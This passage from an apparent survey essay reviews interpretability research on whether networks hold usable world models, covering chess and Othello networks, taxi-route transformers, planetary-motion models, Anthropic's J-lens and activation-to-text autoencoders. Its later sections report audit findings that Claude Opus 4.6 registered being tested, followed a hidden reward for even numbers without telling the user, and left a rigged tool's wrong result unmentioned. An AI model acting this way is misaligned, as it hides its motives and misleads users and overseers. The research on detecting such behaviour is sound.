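Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. The InceptionV1 result shows that training can produce a network with readable neurons, but not that a trained network with a different architecture will have them too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older image network, the directions along which the activations vary most explain the network better than its neurons do and are easier for people to interpret.

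inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged the sparsity result by repeating the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, one expert processes every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

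These figures suggest that a complete account of a large model would be much longer, but they don't make the description of any one neuron false. Another finding from inneratom-ai bears more directly on what neurons mean. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the tokens sent to each expert were already similar to one another. For example, a neuron that receives only text about law will seem to respond only to law.

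Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. All the layers share the activations passed between them, so those activations need a lot of compression. Neurons need less, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the three-in-two example describes the activations between layers, but neurons could still be sensible units for describing what a layer does.

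### Why did Leela's neurons score so badly?

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a low score for neurons doesn't by itself show superposition. Two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two activations without interference, but each activation responds to both features, so both activations would seem hard to interpret.

The score also measured only whether the active squares looked alike to raters, which is one of several things people mean by an interpretable unit. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists others, including having a short description and playing a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron would do badly by the raters' standard, even though its effect on the output is easy to state.

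Leela may also have too few neurons for each to respond to something narrow. Monroe and colleagues describe a Leela network with the same depth and width as BT4 that has 1,536 neurons per layer, or about 23,000 in all. Even the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000, judging by inneratom-ai's figures. BT4's raters could choose from 16,384 transcoder features per layer. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image networks cover broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car. A neuron that covers many kinds of threat could easily look inconsistent to someone comparing a handful of boards.

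Board games also provide evidence for the other side. Singh and colleagues' decision trees could replace many of Othello-GPT's neurons. Those neurons were readable given a way to write down combinations of squares, which three raters looking at boards did not have.

Researchers could settle much of this on Leela itself by writing rules for a random sample of neurons and of transcoder features, comparing the rules' precision and recall, and recording which moves each unit makes more or less likely. If the neurons still did much worse, that would justify using transcoders. If the neurons did about as well, the rating of 2.05 would mostly reflect how hard it is to guess a neuron's role from the squares where it is active.

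## A network trained on taxi routes: does it hold a map?

Balogh and Jelasity took illegal moves as evidence that their chess models made little use of the boards decoded from them. Other researchers went further and concluded that networks trained on routes through Manhattan had no accurate map, because the routes the networks produced did not fit any possible street map. A later study of the activations found that the best of these networks does contain an accurate map, and that most of its mistakes have another cause.

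### Learning from lists of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built their training data from a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running in one of eight compass directions. One training set contains the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contains shortest routes calculated after randomly altering the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks.

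Each training example lists the starting intersection, the destination and the turns between them, such as "N NW NE E", followed by an end marker. The intersections appear only as arbitrary tokens, without coordinates. Like Othello-GPT, the network has to work out the current position from the moves.

All three networks passed the usual checks. Their most probable turn was almost always legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. For new pairs of start and destination, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes decoded the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

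### Testing whether the routes are coherent

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a network tracks the board, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

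The difference between two positions may show up only many moves later, so Vafa and colleagues tested longer continuations. In the taxi task, the current intersection and the destination determine what may follow, so two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations. The compression test samples 30 complete continuations after the first route and checks them after the second. The pair fails if the network gives any turn in them a probability below 1%.

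The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal after the first route but not after the second, and the test measures how many of these the network identifies. The table also shows how many routes stayed valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression test passed | Continuations told apart | Valid with 10% of turns replaced | Valid with 75% replaced |
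|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| shortest, with simulated traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The compression test is strict. If each of a pair's 30 continuations had an independent 97.7% chance of passing, about half of the pairs would fail (0.977^30 ≈ 0.5). When Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%.

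The distinction test is also unfair to the networks trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would get a low score even if it represented every street. The detours are a fairer test of what these networks can do, although the training data contains no routes that have already left the shortest path.

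### The impossible street map

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program starts with the real intersections and adds real streets wherever a route follows them. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the program adds a made-up street, whichever one lets the rest of the route continue longest.

The map reconstructed from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes was badly distorted. Some streets labelled "north-west" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers across several blocks. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

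The control rules out only errors in which a single direction is wrong and the rest of the route is right. A network that loses track of the taxi's position will produce turns that fit another intersection, perhaps many blocks away, and the program may have to add a long street that doesn't exist to reach it. So a network with an accurate map but poor tracking could produce the same tangled map.

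### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained on Othello. The network trained on random games passed the compression test for 98% of boards, while the one trained on championship games passed it for none. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

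This agrees with the evidence from inside the networks. Edits to the internal representation of the board worked well on the network trained on random games and, according to Karvonen, poorly on one trained on human championship games. Random play covers far more positions than expert play, just as random walks cover more of Manhattan than shortest routes do. But there were also far fewer championship games to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

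Because the tests use only a model's outputs, Vafa and colleagues could also apply a version of them to large language models. They gave the models clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after another set that left the same seating arrangements possible.

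### Moving the taxi inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and 1,600 activations for each token. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections:

$$\mathbf{u}_v = \mathbf{c}_v - \bar{\mathbf{c}}$$

At layer 18, these directions correctly identified the current intersection on at least nine out of ten visits in new rides for 99.6% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had already reached 99% with a linear probe, so this adds little. The two groups disagree about whether the network has a coherent map and uses it, which decoding alone can't settle.

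Beckmann and colleagues therefore edited the position. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that were each one move from the destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the activations at layer 11 to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 1.5\,\mathbf{u}_T - 1.5\,\mathbf{u}_X$$

If the network uses this position, it should now choose the turn that leads from *T* to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. They had chosen the strength of the edit on the same 200 cases, but in a larger set of 24,877, the edit still worked in more than half of the cases for 94% of the intersections tested.

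An edit that conveyed only which turns are legal at *T* would succeed about half the time, because an intersection has only about two exits on average. The 93% success rate is well above that. Still, the directions of other intersections with the same exits as *T* would be a better control than random ones.

### Does the network represent the streets?

A map also has to record which intersections the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues first applied the network's output step to each intersection's average activations. This gave the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections, but it did not show where those turns lead.

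In the next test, the researchers added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the network a turn as input, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Because the network itself computes the move from one intersection to the next, the result is good evidence that it has learned how they connect.

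They also trained a linear probe for each of the eight turns to predict the next intersection from activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections held out of training. But much of Manhattan is a grid, and the intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe could get some of these right by learning a general shift, such as one block north. The probes are therefore weaker evidence than the first test that the network represents individual streets.

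The two tests sometimes give conflicting results. During the training of a smaller network, the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83% while the share of streets with the correct intersection in the top five fell from 59% to 32%. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes more because the other test uses an artificial input with only one earlier position. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for streets is still less secure than the evidence for intersections.

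### Keeping track of position and direction

To find out how the network locates the taxi, Beckmann and colleagues erased position information from earlier moves in rides of 27 to 34 moves. Accuracy in decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%, but was 91.7% when they kept the positions from the last six moves. Erasing information about the past moves, instead of the positions, left accuracy at 99%. The network thus mostly updates recent positions instead of adding up all the turns from the start.

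Rides last up to 99 moves, but the position is already decodable at layer 18. As in Othello-GPT, the network has too few layers to update the position separately after every move, so some updates must cover several moves at once.

A separate part of the activations, which the researchers call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination as an angle. When they set this angle to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the network reached 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, but more than 99% of its moves remained legal. Removing a random plane of the same size made no difference.

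The network's position representation accounts for which turns are legal, and the compass accounts for which legal turn it prefers. Another direction in the activations controls how indirect the routes are. Shifting the activations along this direction shortened successful routes from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest possible length. The network's usual detours therefore come more from the random walks it learned to imitate than from any gap in its map.

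### Why a network with a good map makes illegal turns

Vafa and colleagues had drawn their map from difficult routes, in which the typical destination was 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues generated such rides, 8.5% included an illegal turn. More than half of these turns occurred at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 moves still to go. Such situations made up 5.4% of the difficult rides but only 0.1% of rides like those in training.

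In these situations, the part of the activations that marks the correct intersection becomes weaker. This matters because the intersection directions overlap, a case of superposition. Most of the variation among the 4,516 directions lies in just 244 dimensions, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. If the true intersection has strength *s*, and its direction has a cosine similarity of *k* with that of another, the other receives *sk* from the same signal. Interference from the rest of the activations must then add more than

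$$s(1-k)$$

for the wrong intersection to become the most active. The following table applies this formula to the median values that Beckmann and colleagues report for three kinds of error. Since these are separate medians, the last column is only approximate.

| Error | Strength of true position | Similarity to wrong intersection | Interference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong intersection, but legal turn | 360 | 0.65 | 126 |
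| somewhat similar intersection, illegal turn | 244 | 0.38 | 151 |
| unrelated intersection, illegal turn | 171 | 0.08 | 157 |

As the signal for the true position weakens, about the same amount of interference can activate an intersection much less similar to the true one. In some repairs, the researchers raised the true position to 509, and at that level it would take interference of about 468 to activate an unrelated intersection. The second and third kinds of error account for 25% and 29% of illegal turns. In another 24%, the correct intersection is still the most active, but weaker signals for wrong ones make an illegal turn too probable. In 16%, a feature that promotes stopping is also active.

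The first kind of error is usually harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, a turn that is legal at one is also legal at the other. The positions from earlier moves can then help it recover.

### Repairing the position

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the direction that represents the true intersection to the network's activations at layer 11 after every move. The share of difficult rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. If the map had been wrong, a stronger signal for the correct intersection should not have helped so much.

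The repair helped less on the other tests. With forced detours, the share of rides that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so about three quarters of the failures remained. Some of the failed rides ended in the wrong place without making an illegal turn. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Poor tracking explains much, but perhaps not all, of the behaviour that Vafa and colleagues observed.

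A further experiment shows why compression scores were low. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. When they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination, the pass rate fell from 98% for destinations up to 4 moves away to 17% for those more than 60 moves away. The test therefore mostly measured whether the network could complete a long continuation.

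A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in its training, a smaller network scored 0.40 even though fewer than 2% of its difficult rides stayed on real streets. A network can score well by continuing two routes in the same wrong way.

### What remains of the negative result

Vafa and colleagues count a network as recovering the map only if it allows exactly the legal sequences. The random-walk network still fails by that definition. Beckmann and colleagues' results undermine the inference from incoherent routes to an incoherent internal map, but the routing failures still matter to someone who needs directions, whichever part of the network causes them.

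The other networks have much less of a map inside them. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the networks trained on shortest routes and to a narrower random-walk network with 384 activations per token.

| Network | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | Exact set of legal turns recovered | Difficult rides with only legal turns | Success with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
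| shortest routes | 12.7% | 18.1% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| shortest, with simulated traffic | 17.1% | 22.3% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| random walks | 99.6% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| random walks, narrower | 99.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The amount of training can't explain this difference. The network trained with simulated traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, while the large random-walk network processed 4.7 billion. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a bad turn, so a network can predict them well without representing every intersection precisely.

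The low percentages depend partly on the method. In a separate experiment on the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe decoded the position with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. But edits that used the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits that used the averaged ones. The network's activations therefore contain the position, but neither kind of direction gives much control over its turns. Both networks trained on shortest routes have a working goal compass, which may help them find good routes without a precise map.

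The narrower random-walk network's map is about as accurate as the large network's, but it activates the wrong intersection less often, in 0.56% of steps on difficult rides compared with 1.52% for the large network. It also trained on the data six times instead of once, so its size may not be the reason.

This narrower network comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so training it to predict the next token does little to make it keep a compact summary of the past. Teoh and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an added objective, which was that a small extra model could predict the network's next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. This version activated the wrong intersection in only 0.24% of steps. The probes for streets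 also did better on it, at 94.8% compared with 81.9%, as one would expect from an objective that rewards representing what each move leads to.

### Testing what a network learns next

The measurements so far concern the task the networks were trained on. Vafa and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with tests they also applied to Othello. These tests check whether a network uses its supposed world model to learn a new task from a few examples. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the aim is a test bed of problems with known answers, to help judge whether to trust a model when the answer is unknown.

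Their main example is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had a coefficient of determination (*R*²) above 0.9999.

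They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the correct answer for 1% of the positions in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers trained it more on about 10,000 systems, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, including one that made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a simple method that received the true masses and positions.

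These results are strong evidence that the network did not generalise by Newton's law, but it may have learned another way of describing the orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first point to a problem with the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the tokens for neighbouring positions initially had nothing in common. Even after training, a linear readout of the tokens' vectors recovered the coordinates with an *r*² of only 0.86. The network could hardly calculate distances accurately from such vectors.

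Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. In a network that received two past positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an *r*² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. In one that received 100, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The 100-position network, which appears to fit an ellipse as Kepler did, made better long-range predictions.

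A network can therefore have an accurate model of its data without having Newton's law. But the evidence that either network uses the decoded quantities is weaker than in the taxi case, because Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations. Their simulations also gave every sun the same gravitational strength, so the force they probed for depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier experiment, the masses varied and the network had to infer their effects.

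### Grouping positions by what can happen next

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in this way and found that they tended to group boards by their legal moves. Their transformer scored 0.46, where 1 is perfect, at telling apart boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves.

The random labels in that test may exaggerate the problem, because nothing about the individual squares helped to predict another board's label. The same paper reports a more natural task, deciding whether black or white has more discs. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy on this task, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, so what the first model had learned about the game clearly helped.

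Beckmann and colleagues reply that grouping by legal moves "can coexist with real world modeling". In the large random-walk network, 91% of intersection directions are closer to the average for intersections with the same set of exits than to the average for any other set. Nearly all of the directions can still be told apart, and edits show that the network uses the differences between them.

The narrower random-walk network first learned which turns were possible, then learned to distinguish between intersections that offered the same ones. After 1,500 training steps, it recovered the exact set of legal turns for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections were reliably decodable. By step 300,000, the figures were 99% and 99.6%. If training stops early, or the data seldom requires distinguishing between intersections with the same legal turns, a network could learn only to group them.

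## Large language models, where the true state is rarely known

For chess games and taxi rides, researchers could check their probes and edits against a known answer. Large language models process contracts, recipes and political arguments, and nobody can write down everything such texts imply about the world. Researchers therefore started with isolated facts they could look up.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark ran Llama-2 models on the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. Other probes predicted dates, such as the year a historical figure died. The probes also worked on names they hadn't been trained on. Since the name "Lyon" doesn't contain the city's coordinates, the models must have learned something about where places are.

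How much the models had learned is less clear, because a probe that detected only the country would put Lyon within a few hundred kilometres of its true location. The location of Lyon is also a stored fact, whereas a board representation changes with every move. The closest equivalent to a board representation in a language model would be a record of what the current text has established.

### Rebuilding activations from symbols

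Part of what a text establishes is who did what to whom. If a model's activations were just the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each word, called a filler, with its position in the structure, called a role, such as subject or object. Their formula for the activations is

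$$\mathbf{h} \approx W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **f**ᵢ and **r**ᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. *W* and **b** convert the result into the network's coordinates. Suppose the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), whereas without roles both would be 4.

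To test the idea, the researchers choose a set of roles, train the formula to match a network's activations, then replace the real activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still solves its task. In small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, the replacement worked at least 97% of the time on average for every task and architecture when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. Defining a letter's role by its neighbours worked less well, even though that scheme has 729 roles instead of 21 and so gives the formula more numbers to adjust. Having more adjustable numbers therefore doesn't alone explain the success.

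The most extensive experiment tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. When the formula replaced the activations for the problem at every layer, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's activations had to include information about all the earlier tokens.

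The formula has an advantage over the model because the researchers' parser gives it the correct words and roles, so it can supply information that the real activations encode only weakly. In a related test, a separate network reconstructed sentences from the activations at the full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, this network got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model follows the symbolic structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula may also have restored words that the model had partly lost.

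Editing the model's activations is a better test, because most of what the model computed stays in place. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role. This should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only a word's own activations was usually enough to change the word, but worked much less often for changing its role. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over the later tokens.

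A model could also pass these tests with a separate label for every combination, such as "cats as subject". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while training the formula. If the model used separate labels, the formula could only guess the order of the withheld words, and with three such words it would be right one time in six. On all of GPT-OSS's six tasks except arithmetic, the formula did far better than guessing when several combinations were withheld.

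A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the roles the researchers chose. For example, roles based on position from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. The method also needs a parser to assign the roles, so it extends the board-game approach only to texts whose structure someone can already write down.

### Representations that go unused

A text can also define a small world of its own. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an arbitrary ordinary word to each square of a hidden grid. They then gave models the words along a long random walk between neighbouring squares. After enough of the walk, the distances between the words' activations came to resemble the distances on the grid, as an earlier study had found.

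The researchers then tested whether four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, could use this map. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it appeared at the start of their own reply. They often failed when it appeared in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

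The second task followed the walk with examples that each paired a word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. The models did poorly on most versions and reached about 40% accuracy on 4-by-4 grids. Even 40% may not require a map, because the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule. The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk.

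Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that they can be decoded but the model does not use them in the new task. The map may be a by-product. Words from neighbouring squares repeatedly appear side by side, so a network that mixes information from adjacent words will give them similar activations, whether or not any later layer uses the similarity.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The more important result for interpretability is that the open models' activations contained more information than the models could use.

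### The J-space

Anthropic's researchers approached the problem from the other direction, by looking for activations that affect what a model could say. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applied it to the company's Claude models. If **h**<sub>ℓ,t</sub> stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, the method computes

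$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. Applying the model's usual output step to *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>**h** gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and each word has its own direction in the activations. Nanda and colleagues had applied Othello-GPT's output step directly to earlier layers, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The J-lens corrects for differences between the layers' coordinates.

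The J-space consists of the activations that combine a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

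The direction for "ant" might partly encode the answer "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate steps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, as they should if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

They also built a representation of each intermediate step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply that step. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

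| Part swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| word directions from the J-lens | 60% |
| part of the averaged representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| remainder | 28% |
| remainder, with the J-space readings held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in these representations, yet it produced most of the effect.

The same lens reading can matter for one task and not another. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether it was asked to continue the text or to name a famous author in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine tasks bypass the J-space. However, they made the swap only in the question, so the model could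 still have taken the language from the unedited passage.

Conversely, a model may use a concept in a form that the lens does not show. When Claude continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in the right place although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

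The word "workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find several close similarities between the J-space and the workspace they attribute to the human brain. Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space has many of that workspace's functions but only some of its structure, and they take no position on subjective experience. Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels anything, as Axios points out in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

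### Translating activations into text

The J-lens produces lists of words, which cannot express "the user asked for an odd number, but even ones earn a reward". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore trained a language model to describe activations in full sentences. One copy of the model, the verbaliser *V*, turns the activations **h** into text. A second copy, the reconstructor *R*, turns the text back into activations. Training reduces the error

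$$\left\|\mathbf{h}-R(V(\mathbf{h}))\right\|^2$$

The reconstructor receives only the text, so a description that leaves out something important should produce a larger error. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Queen, the chess model that reads Leela's activations, had no such reconstruction constraint on its explanations.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The harder problem is that the reconstructor is also a language model. If the verbaliser summarises the original passage well, the reconstructor can process the summary much as the original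 model processed the passage, and produce similar activations. The summary would then describe the passage accurately without explaining how the model interpreted it.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and training did not make them less frequent. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

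### Checking a translation without an answer key

Readers can check a claim about the passage by reading the passage, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested what should happen if such a claim were true.

One approach is to derive a prediction about something outside the activations and check it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they then found such data. This is good evidence for the descriptions because the faulty examples existed independently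 of the verbaliser.

The researchers also predicted how often the descriptions would mention being tested. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned this more often in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. A conversation counted as positive if a grader flagged the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens. If descriptions wrongly mentioned tests at just 1% of tokens, independently of each other, 39% of conversations would be flagged. Only 2 of 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. False alarms therefore seem rare in ordinary use. But the verbaliser could produce the same pattern by detecting that a conversation's content resembles a test, even if Opus 4.6 had not done so.

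Interventions can help separate these possibilities. The researchers edit a description, convert both versions into activations and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 appeared to be planning to end the second line of a rhyme with "rabbit" before it wrote the line. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and changing related words, redirected the rhyme about half the time. However, the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

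Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and edited the activations accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't directly promote any number, so the description probably captured something that influenced the choice. Still, the word "penalty" might have made the model more careful to obey the user. Asking for any number instead of an odd one would distinguish these explanations.

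Researchers can also plant the fact that a translation should reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and asked them to find the cause. Agents that could read the descriptions succeeded more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the model's training data. Because the cause was planted, researchers can check the agents' answers against it, much as they can check a translation against the board in Othello. Success shows that the descriptions can lead an investigator to a hidden cause, but not that every sentence in them is true. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

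Gurnee and colleagues similarly planted single concepts. They told Claude that its activations might contain an implanted thought, and they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations for the user's message. In most trials, the model named the right word when asked what it detected. This tests the model's own report instead of a separate translator's. The researchers know exactly what they added, so they can check the answer.

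A second method of reading the same activations can support a translation. While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then estimated how much individual features contributed to the answer. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and that the model relied more on this early answer than on the tool's result. They suggest using the descriptions as a quick source of hypotheses to test with slower methods.

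## What makes a representation functional: the criteria applied to the cases

People explain a network's behaviour by what it "prefers" or "has worked out". Such explanations can predict the behaviour well even if nothing inside the network corresponds to them. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several criteria for judging whether something inside a network corresponds to such an explanation.

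### Descriptions that match nothing inside

In an essay from the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reports that the designer of a chess program said a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. Knowing this helps an opponent, who can plan to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program contains an instruction to get the queen out early, or anything equivalent to one.

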